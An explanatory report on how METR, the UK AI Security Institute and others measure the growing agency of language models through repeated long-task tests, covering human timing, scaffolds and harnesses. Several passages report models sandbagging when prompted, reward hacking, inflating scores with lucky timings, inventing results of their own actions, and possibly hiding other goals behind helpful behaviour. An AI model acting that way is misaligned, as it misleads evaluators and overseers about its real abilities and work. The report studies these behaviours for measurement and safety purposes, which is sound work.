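# Tracking the agency of large language models through repeated tests across developers

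## Agents, agency and what repeated testing adds

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from an enormous body of text and writes text in response to what it is given. Developers increasingly connect these models to software tools and give them tasks with many steps, such as repairing a program or compiling a literature review. Several organisations test each new leading model on the same kind of long task, whichever company built it, and plot the results by date to see how fast language models are gaining the ability to act on their own.

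The best-known series comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes it as a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California, that was founded in 2023 and is funded mainly by private philanthropy, with free computing credits from the large AI companies. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body also founded in 2023, had studied more than 30 leading systems by the time it reported on two years of testing in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) into a single score per model.

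All of them concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. Models lose this label quickly. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but no longer is. In late November 2026, the term fits OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, two of the models Zvi compares in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

### From model to agent

A language model by itself can only return text. It becomes an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and can take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. The software that makes this possible is called a scaffold, or harness. It gives the model tools such as a command line or a web browser, manages the model's memory and runs the loop.

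Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* describes one of METR's published tasks, in which the agent must write functions that process payments and catch duplicates when payments arrive asynchronously, from different time zones and in different currencies. The specification is 3,000 words long, and human experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes to complete the task.

In an invented example, a run might start with the scaffold sending the model the specification and a list of the commands it may use. The model replies with a command to list the files in the working folder, and the scaffold executes it and sends back the listing. The model then writes a first version of the matching function, which the scaffold saves, and sends a command to try it on some sample payments. The output shows that the function missed a duplicate because it compared the clock times of two payments, one stamped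 in Tokyo and the other in London, without converting them. The model receives this output as part of its next input and replies with a corrected function and a command to test it again. The cycle continues until the model submits its work or reaches a limit on time or on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A scoring program then checks the result. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* similarly describes its own test agents as a model plus a scaffold that supplies tools and manages the loop.

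### Agency as a matter of degree

Plenty of software does some of this, and a sharp line between agents and everything else would be hard to defend. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, do not try to draw one. They name four characteristics and count a system as having more agency the more of them it has, particularly in combination:

- Underspecification: how far the system can reach a goal without concrete instructions on how to reach it.
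- Directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world with no human in between.
- Goal-directedness: how far it behaves as if its makers had built it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning: how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions that reach far ahead.

The paper gives the example of a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, opens the papers, follows their references and writes the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does all of these steps itself. The user no longer has to specify which papers are relevant but, as the paper notes in passing, also loses the option of doing so.

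Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions of an agent from computer science and arrived at four dimensions for describing agents. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control. Efficacy is causal impact, which depends on how much the agent can change its environment and how much that environment matters. A simulation counts for less than a setting where people carry out the agent's suggestions, which counts for less than the physical world. Goal complexity ranges from a single aim pursued directly to many subgoals that the agent has to balance and put in order. Generality is the breadth of tasks the agent can handle. Each dimension has levels from 0 to 5, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel used to rate the Go-playing system AlphaGo, two language models and a Waymo self-driving car.

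| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they show that agency has no single ordering. The car ranks above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on autonomy and efficacy but below it on generality, so which is "more agentic" depends on the property being compared.

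The two lists overlap only partly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat autonomy as a component of agency, while Chan and colleagues separate the two. Chan and colleagues consider many factory robots autonomous because they run for long periods without an operator, but not agentic because they affect only the product they are making. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 scholarly works, adds the ability to coordinate with other agents. Neither of the first two accounts requires a system to be conscious or to have beliefs like a person's, and Chan and colleagues insist that calling a system agentic does not shift responsibility from its makers to the machine.

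Long tasks test only some aspects of agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest measuring goal complexity by the length of the tasks a system can reliably complete, relative to the effort people need for comparable tasks. This is close to what METR measures. Long tasks hardly test efficacy, because the agent works in a test environment where its actions have no consequences for anyone. They only partly test how an agent handles underspecification. In the payments task, the agent has to find its own method, but 3,000 words specify the goal, whereas the top level of goal complexity in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme includes interpreting objectives that nobody has fully spelled out.

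### Capability, tendency and granted autonomy

Public discussion often uses the word "autonomy" for three different things: what a model can do, what it tends to do unasked, and how much freedom its users give it. A score on a hard task is evidence of the first.

The UK institute's work on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, illustrates the difference between what a model can do and what it tends to do. Its researchers found that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but had seen no evidence of models doing so spontaneously. That finding covers models released up to October 2025 and may not hold for later ones. A year later, Zvi described GPT-6.2 Astra as solving extremely hard problems while often missing what the user wanted, and warned of sandbagging and of reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting the scoring). This is one commentator's reading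 of early use, not a controlled test, but it is a fair example of how a model's capabilities can improve while its tendencies get worse.

The people and firms that use a model set its granted autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy levels largely describe this kind of autonomy. At level 2 the person in charge must stay engaged and be ready to take over at any time, at level 4 the system works alone in certain circumstances, and at level 5 there is no oversight. A bank could run even the most capable model at level 2. Usage can also change much faster than ability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. Such a large increase within a month probably reflects how researchers chose to work more than what the models had learned to do.

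The confusion is greatest over running time. Rodriguez recalls in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by late 2025 Anthropic said Claude could work on its own for more than 30 hours. Around the same time, the longest time horizon in METR's series (the length of task, in human working time, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time) was about five hours. The two numbers are compatible because METR's figure measures how difficult a task is, based on how long it takes people. METR says explicitly that the figure is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. An agent can also run for 30 hours on work that is long but not hard.

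### What a series adds to a test at release

Developers publish test scores with nearly every new model, but it takes a series of scores over time to show how fast models are changing. In late 2023, the best models that the UK institute tested succeeded less than 5% of the time on software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025, they succeeded more than 40% of the time. Neither number alone would show that models had improved. Scores published at release seldom allow this comparison. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, from Second Thoughts, explains that models master each benchmark soon after it appears, someone writes a harder one, and the scores on the two have no common unit. METR gets around this by grading every task by the time a skilled person needs for it, which puts tasks that take a few seconds and tasks that take eight hours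 on one scale.

A test series run by outsiders can also compare developers. OpenAI's own figures could form a useful trend. Between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. But these figures cover only OpenAI's models on OpenAI's work, so they can't show whether Anthropic or Google is ahead. METR's log of results includes models from those three companies and from xAI, DeepSeek and other Chinese developers. The UK institute, however, states that its report is not meant to rank models or developers and should not be read as a forecast.

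Others do extrapolate from a series of results to make forecasts, with mixed success so far. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR researcher, grew out of predictions she had made only a month earlier. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a best time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and her forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative to her. In February METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, though Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues the opposite, citing OpenAI's internal data: extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate the length of task that agents manage in real research. He and the METR researcher can both be right, because a trend in test scores is a basis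 for predicting later scores, and how well those scores carry over to ordinary work is a separate question.

### Four conditions

A series of tests can be relied on in this way only if its tasks and testing conditions stay comparable from one model to the next, it produces results regularly, and it covers all leading developers. No existing series fully meets all these requirements.

Comparable tasks are difficult to maintain because a fixed set becomes too easy as models improve. Lee explains that METR needs some tasks that a model can solve and some that it cannot to bracket its ability, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones available. Adding harder tasks makes new results harder to compare with earlier ones. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, it did not re-run the models from before 2023, so METR (2026) warned that growth rates on the old and new suites cannot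 be compared directly over the whole period. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Data from daily work are even harder to compare over time. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed the tasks they hand to agents as the agents improved, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The rise from 23% to 46% understates the progress if staff moved on to harder tasks, and overstates it if they learned to pick the ones agents are good at.

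Test conditions matter because every test involves a model together with a scaffold. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that the same model's profile may vary hugely with the tools around it. The UK institute found that on SWE-bench, a public set of software engineering problems, the best scaffolds from outside developers raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the best model with a minimal scaffold in late 2024, when the gap was widest. If one company's model were tested with such a scaffold and its rival's were not, a chart comparing them would make a difference in scaffolds look like a difference between models.

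How often agency should be measured depends on how fast it is changing. The International AI Safety Report, a survey for policymakers backed by 30 countries, first appeared in January 2025 as a yearly publication. Its leaders issued an interim update before the end of the year, and Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explained why in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. They cite a finding that the length of software tasks the best systems could complete half the time grew from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August of that year. METR publishes measurements more often, but at uneven intervals. It added models on two consecutive days in February 2026, after a gap of more than six weeks, and it says that a long time can pass between starting a measurement and publishing it.

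Outside testers have the least control over which models they can cover. METR tells readers not to treat its page as a complete record of the most capable models. Its capacity is limited, and the version of the page whose update log ends on 8 May 2026 lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon. The page also covers only public models, while companies keep stronger ones in-house. Rodriguez reports that during METR's 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026, its staff saw test scores for three internal models that were better than anything the public had used. A chart of public models therefore lags behind the most capable models, and outsiders can learn by how much only when a developer gives them access.

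## Choosing tasks that test agency and timing people on them

METR has used an enlarged task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, since January 2026. It has 228 tasks in 79 families, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). A family is a group of similar tasks, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes. The tasks come from the same three collections that Kwa, West and colleagues used for the original suite of 170 tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

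| Collection | Tasks in the 2025 suite | Human completion time | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps of software work |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Research engineering in machine learning |

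In one of the shortest tasks, the agent must identify which of four files, run.sh, run.txt, run.py or run.md, is a shell script (a list of commands for the operating system). People need about three seconds. In a 56-minute task, the agent must infer from example files how to convert one data format into another, then write a program that does it. In an eight-hour task, the agent gets a tool that tests share trades on past data and must write a version that runs 30 times faster on a graphics processor and keeps every function.

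HCAST's shortest tasks take about a minute, and GPT-3 scored zero on them, so METR wrote the shorter SWAA tasks to extend the series back to 2019. SWAA tasks, such as picking a file name, require no agency, but the longer tasks do. METR wants each long task to be a coherent piece of work that can't be split into independent parts, so it would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

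Every task also needs a program that can score the result, which excludes work that only a person could judge. The tasks differ from ordinary work in other ways too. For instance, the agent never has to deal with other agents.

METR has no rigid rule for which tasks to include, and the choice affects the results. For version 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of a GPT-4 version from late 2023 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. In 2025 the best models had horizons of one to four hours, but *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the original suite fell in that range.

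### How METR times people

For HCAST, METR hires contractors who work in the same computer environment as the agents, generally with the same instructions and tools. METR gives the contractors a target score and asks them to reach it as quickly as they can. It records their screens and audio to catch cheating, such as the use of AI tools.

RE-Bench instead gives testers eight hours to get the best score they can, and an agent passes if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. These testers could use AI tools, which may have raised the score agents have to match. METR's own staff answered the SWAA questions in a web app built to time answers in seconds.

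METR estimates how long a task takes humans by taking the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* times. Suppose five people try a task and three succeed, in 20, 60 and 180 minutes. The product is 216,000 and its cube root is 60, so this counts as a 60-minute task. The ordinary average would be 87 minutes, because the slowest time raises it. Kwa and colleagues prefer the geometric mean because people's times tend to differ by multiples rather than by fixed amounts, and because it predicts models' success better.

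METR excludes the two people who failed. If both gave up but would have succeeded after six hours, including those times would raise the geometric mean to about 123 minutes. In that case, METR would have labelled a two-hour task as a one-hour task, and a model that solved it would get too little credit.

This could matter a lot, because only 286 of the 558 human attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded. Kwa and colleagues expect the largest bias on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed, and say that the series may therefore understate the pace of improvement. They drop the failures because many seem to reveal little about the task. Some testers lacked the expertise, while others stopped for no clear reason. The pay scheme also encouraged testers to give up early on a task if they expected to earn more on another. Calculated in the same way as for models, the testers'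 time horizon would be only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task.

Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A model reads instructions almost instantly, so this part of the human time is a poor measure of how hard the task is for the model. This may help explain why Nguyen and Fithian found almost no relation between human completion time and difficulty for models on tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes. They estimated each task's difficulty from the models' own successes and failures.

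METR has no usable timings for 29% of the tasks in version 1.1 (about 66 tasks), often because too few people succeeded. For these tasks, it uses an expert's estimate or the time somebody took while checking that the task worked. It did the same for 21 of the 169 tasks (about 12%) in the original suite.

Most of the longest tasks have no measured human times. METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but the number with measured times fell from six to five. So whether a model's horizon is measured as 8 or 16 hours depends mainly on tasks with estimated lengths. The far longer tasks METR added in November 2026 are likely to be even harder to time.

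### A small sample from one network

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin considers the human timings a worse problem than the artificial tasks. METR recruited the 140 HCAST testers mainly through its employees' professional networks. They typically had more than three years of experience or a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities. Witkin calculates about three people per task from 286 successful attempts at 97 tasks, and argues that nobody can generalise from three people in one social circle to software engineers at large. He adds that METR paid testers $50 to $100 an hour, so they earned more by working slowly.

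The small number of testers and the way METR recruited them cause different kinds of error. With three people, the time for each task is very uncertain, but random errors partly cancel out across a suite. Kwa and colleagues simulated such errors by multiplying each task's time by a random factor based on the actual spread. They still judged the uncertainty in the trend to be fairly small.

Recruiting from one network could bias all the times in the same direction, and adding more tasks would not fix that. If the testers were all twice as fast as a typical engineer, every task and every model's horizon would look half as long as it should. The doubling time would stay the same unless the bias differed between short and long tasks, as the bias from dropping failed attempts probably does.

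The complaint about pay is weaker, because METR also paid bonuses, as Witkin himself describes. A tester paid $80 an hour for a task that takes two hours on average would get an $80 bonus for succeeding (half the hourly rate times the average time) and another $160 for being the fastest to succeed. Deliberately taking an extra hour would earn the tester $80 but put the $160 at risk. However, a tester with no hope of being the fastest had little reason to hurry.

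According to METR, a two-hour task is one that a person with little or no prior context, such as a new hire or a freelancer, could finish in two hours. METR says its task times probably overestimate how long an expert would need in the course of normal work.

Kwa and colleagues measured how large this gap can be, using real problems from one of METR's own code repositories. The code's maintainers fixed them 5 to 18 times faster than contractors did. One problem took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The success rates of three models from 2024 were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted. If the same ratios applied to METR's task suite, a two-hour horizon would correspond to between 7 and 24 minutes of a maintainer's work. The gap on the suite is probably smaller, because METR designed those tasks to need little context and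 these repairs needed a lot. The experiment covered only a handful of problems, but it suggests Witkin is right that whose time METR measures matters a great deal.

### Expert ratings of difficulty

Asking experts how hard a task is costs much less than paying people to do it. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, sorts its cyber tasks into difficulty levels. SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of problems from the public SWE-bench set, includes time estimates in four bands: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and more than four hours. Raters estimated the time for an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code.

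Kwa and colleagues had contractors attempt six of these tasks. Four from the easiest band took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean of these times is 32.9 minutes, whereas the midpoint the researchers had to assign to the band was 3.9 minutes. The other two tasks, from the one-to-four-hour band, took between two and three hours, in line with their rating.

Because this error is large for easy tasks and small for hard ones, it distorts the trend. Weaker models mostly solve easy tasks, so their horizons come out too short and later progress looks too fast. On SWE-bench Verified, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. Kwa and colleagues think the ratings may account for part of the difference. The result for the two harder tasks is mildly reassuring about METR's use of estimates for its own long tasks, but two tasks are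 very little evidence, and both took far less than eight hours.

### The expenditure horizon

Timings and ratings also usually go with a pass-or-fail score, which treats a near miss like a hopeless attempt, and neither specifies how much an agent may spend. In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon to address both problems. It applies to tasks where the aim is to improve a number, such as the speed of a program.

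METR finds an agent's expenditure horizon by plotting improvement against money spent, once for people and once for the agent. Agents tend to make some cheap gains and then stall, while people keep finding improvements, so the two curves cross. The horizon is the amount of money at which they cross. The agent gives more improvement than people on budgets below that amount, and less on budgets above it.

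The missing budget probably has not distorted the time horizon so far. Kwa and colleagues estimated that more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used METR's data to examine what would happen if agents could spend only a fraction of the human cost on each task. The growth in time horizons barely slowed, even at one thirty-second of that cost. But budgets matter more in AI research, where experiments are expensive.

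METR tried the new measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, the volunteers cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had a language model estimate the hours behind each improvement. METR settled on about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain, which comes to $2,400 at $150 an hour, and rounded this to $2,500.

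It then let six models work on the code as it stood in March 2026, with up to $10,000 each for the model and its experiments. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR re-ran their solutions, because the models had only picked out lucky timings. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best was Claude Opus 4.8, which sped up training by about 1.5%. The project's maintainer would have accepted roughly 70% of the ideas from Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". METR puts the total human effort on the speedrun at about $250,000 and concludes that agents working alone have contributed very little to it.

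These horizons depend heavily on the assumed price of human work, as METR showed by varying it:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

When the assumed cost rises tenfold, the horizon of Opus 4.8 rises 120-fold. At the lowest assumed cost, GPT-5.5 has a slightly higher horizon than Opus 4.8. The expenditure horizon avoids pass-or-fail scoring, but it is at least as sensitive as the time horizon to researchers' assumptions about human effort. It also leaves out people working with agents, which is how most researchers use agents.

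The measure stops working once an agent is better value than people at every budget, because the curves no longer cross. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives some reason to think this point is near for certain kinds of research. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts for eight machine learning problems and took the best human attempt at each as the standard, which is much more demanding than an average of everyone who succeeds. The person or model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate model wrote all the code. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the experts with less than half the computing time (a factor of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37), and an average run cost about a thirtieth as much. It refused one of the eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems that are easy to check and give quick feedback, so their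 results may overstate what the model could do in research where feedback is slow.

### Skill and effort

When an agent fails one of these tests, the score does not show whether it lacked the skill or stopped trying too soon. Kwa and colleagues read 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 and classed half of them as premature abandonment, where the agent gave a nonsensical answer or submitted its work without checking it. METR counts such runs as failures but leaves people who give up out of the human completion times, so it compares all of a model's runs, including the abandoned ones, with only the people who finished the task.

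Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure effort separately. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use the resources and abilities it has to achieve a given goal. The measure compares the model's actual result with the result it could have achieved by making full use of its skills:

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of skills} - \text{random result}}$$

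A value of 1 means the model did as well as its skills allow, even if it did badly, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

One of their tasks was to choose two blocks that would make the tallest possible tower. The model could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement contained a random error, typically around 10% of the block's height, so averaging several measurements would help it choose better. To find out how well a model could measure, the researchers first gave it a single block and asked only for its height. They then used its errors to simulate the towers it would build if it measured just as carefully in the larger task. In an invented example, random choices give an average tower of 15 cm, the simulated towers average 17 cm, and the model's actual towers average 16.5 cm. The model gained 1.5 cm over random choices out of a possible 2 cm, so its goal-directedness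 is 0.75.

Researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in March and April 2025. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified arrangement of blocks when that was its only task, but it did no better than other models when it also had to work out which arrangement to build. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped only a little.

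The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same across four tasks, which suggests that the method measures something about the models themselves. But the experiment was narrow. All the tasks involved blocks, and Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, because they often invented the results of their own actions. The tested models are also well behind those of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents. A model also may not put its full effort into the small tasks used to estimate its skill, in which case the method overstates its goal-directedness.

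Even so, the distinction affects how to read a rising time horizon. If developers trained a model to check its work and keep going, its horizon would rise even if it had learned nothing new about programming. The cause may not matter much to someone who wants to know what agents can get done, but it matters more to someone worried about agents that pursue a goal by harmful means, since Everitt and colleagues regard strong goal-directedness as a precondition for that.

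Their experiment also covers only the goal given in the prompt. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with other goals may still look competent and helpful, because behaving well can serve those goals too. An automatic score on a timed task would be the same whether or not the system had other goals.

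## Giving different developers' models the same test

Each new point on METR's chart takes at least one to two weeks of work. The test runs should need only about a day, and METR spends the rest of the time preparing the model, restarting runs that break and checking the results.

### One evaluation, step by step

To test a model, METR's staff first need access to it and some time to learn how it behaves. If the model isn't public, they also have to set up access controls and debug an unfamiliar API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model. If anyone can download the model, many companies may host it, and METR has to find a host that runs it correctly and, because some of the tasks are private, stores none of the requests.

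In the next step, elicitation, METR's staff try the model on a small "dev set" of tasks, choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability, such as a model writing commands in a format the scaffold can't read. The scaffolds include two general-purpose ones, ReAct and Triframe, as well as Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. METR therefore gives every model the same tasks, but the scaffold may differ.

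The results that count come from a separate, larger test set, because scores on the tasks used to develop a scaffold can overstate how much it helps. In *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the scaffold of another model, LongCat-2.0, over four rounds, using three tasks as a guide. On a scale from 0 to 1, LongCat's average score rose by 0.12 on those three tasks but by only 0.06 on other tasks of the same type, and there was no clear gain on unrelated types of task.

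METR then starts six independent runs of each task, about 1,000 in all, and every run has a limit on tokens and time. It repeats tasks because agents are inconsistent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With a single run per task, luck would decide the mixed cases. Six runs still give only a rough estimate for any one task. If a model's true success rate on a task is 50%, the standard error of the measured rate is

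$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{6}} \approx 0.20,$$

or 20 percentage points, though errors of this kind partly cancel out over a whole suite.

Many evaluations need restarts because the software that runs the tasks breaks or a task needs fixing. After the runs finish, METR checks that the model had enough tokens and looks for reward hacking, and several people review the suspicious runs before settling the final scores. It publishes the result when the model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in.

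If METR fixes a task while testing a new model, the results are harder to compare with those of earlier models, which faced the broken version. Retesting all the earlier models would solve this, but that is often impossible. When METR moved to its enlarged suite and to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, it re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of the 33 models that had one. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains that some models were no longer available, others had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed significant changes to the scaffold.

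Human scoring adds a further difficulty. In one task in the November 2026 update, models design new AI evaluations and METR's own researchers score them, as Newsroom America reports. Unlike a scoring program, researchers may change their standard after seeing a year of better submissions.

### A shared scaffold or each developer's own

Running every model in the same scaffold ensures that differences in scores don't come from differences between scaffolds. However, the shared scaffold may suit one company's model better than another's, because developers train their models to work with particular tools and ways of managing memory. Letting each model use its developer's scaffold shows more of what the model can do and is closer to what customers get. But the test then compares products, so a company can move ahead by writing better software around the same model.

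The most striking evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then reach the goal. The score depends on how many actions the model takes compared with people, so a model can finish a game and still score badly. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on games that it doesn't publish. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives results for two harnesses and six settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

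| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

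Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness with reasoning at its maximum. The two setups differ mainly in memory. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and it uses compaction to replace the older parts of a long conversation with a summary.

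OpenAI had complained about this two months earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support its diagnosis.

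ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses. It keeps the Standard harness because that harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and because ARC Prize thinks a truly general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. This is reasonable if deciding what to remember is part of the ability being tested. The Provider Adapter better shows what Astra can do in practice, since people use the model with its memory features on. But Astra's scores with the Provider Adapter are all so close to 100% that they barely distinguish its reasoning settings, and would be even less useful for comparing future models.

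Comparing scores across the two harnesses is misleading. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave a score of 99.9%, which many reports compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. TNW, a technology site, made this comparison in its own launch coverage, as it later acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. When both models used the Standard harness, Astra's score was about eight times Sol's, not thirteen times, so Astra was still far ahead, but by less than those reports suggested.

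A harness can also make the comparison with people unfair. ARC Prize tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. Astra wrote maze solvers and a program that predicted where the guards in one game would move. The human testers had no such tools, or even a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the performance of the model and its tools together.

### Whether the scaffold changes the ranking

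ARC Prize's figures cover only one company's models. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AGENCYBENCH*, found that the choice of scaffold does not raise every model's score by the same amount, so it can affect comparisons between companies. Their benchmark groups long software and research tasks into 32 scenarios, and they ran ten of these in their own scaffold, Anthropic's and OpenAI's. The scores are the percentage of grading criteria each model met.

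| Model | Researchers' scaffold | Anthropic's scaffold | OpenAI's scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 50.8 | 71.3 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 44.6 | 37.7 |
| GLM-4.6 | 33.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 |

GPT-5.2 beats Claude by 6.6 points in the researchers' scaffold, but Claude wins by 12.6 points when each model uses its own developer's scaffold. Gemini's score hardly changes. Ten scenarios is a small sample, and an older Claude model gave the agents feedback and did part of the grading, which could have favoured Claude. However, the automatic grades agreed closely with those of human experts on 50 tasks, and a biased grader wouldn't explain why Claude did so much worse outside Anthropic's scaffold.

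The experiment in *Beyond Final Scores*, from August, suggests the opposite. It tested seven models on 36 tasks in which an agent receives a working but deliberately poor solution, such as a slow program, and has between 2 and 12 hours to improve it. Each model attempted each task three times, for 756 runs in total. A program scored each final version between 0 and 1, relative to the starting solution and an expert's.

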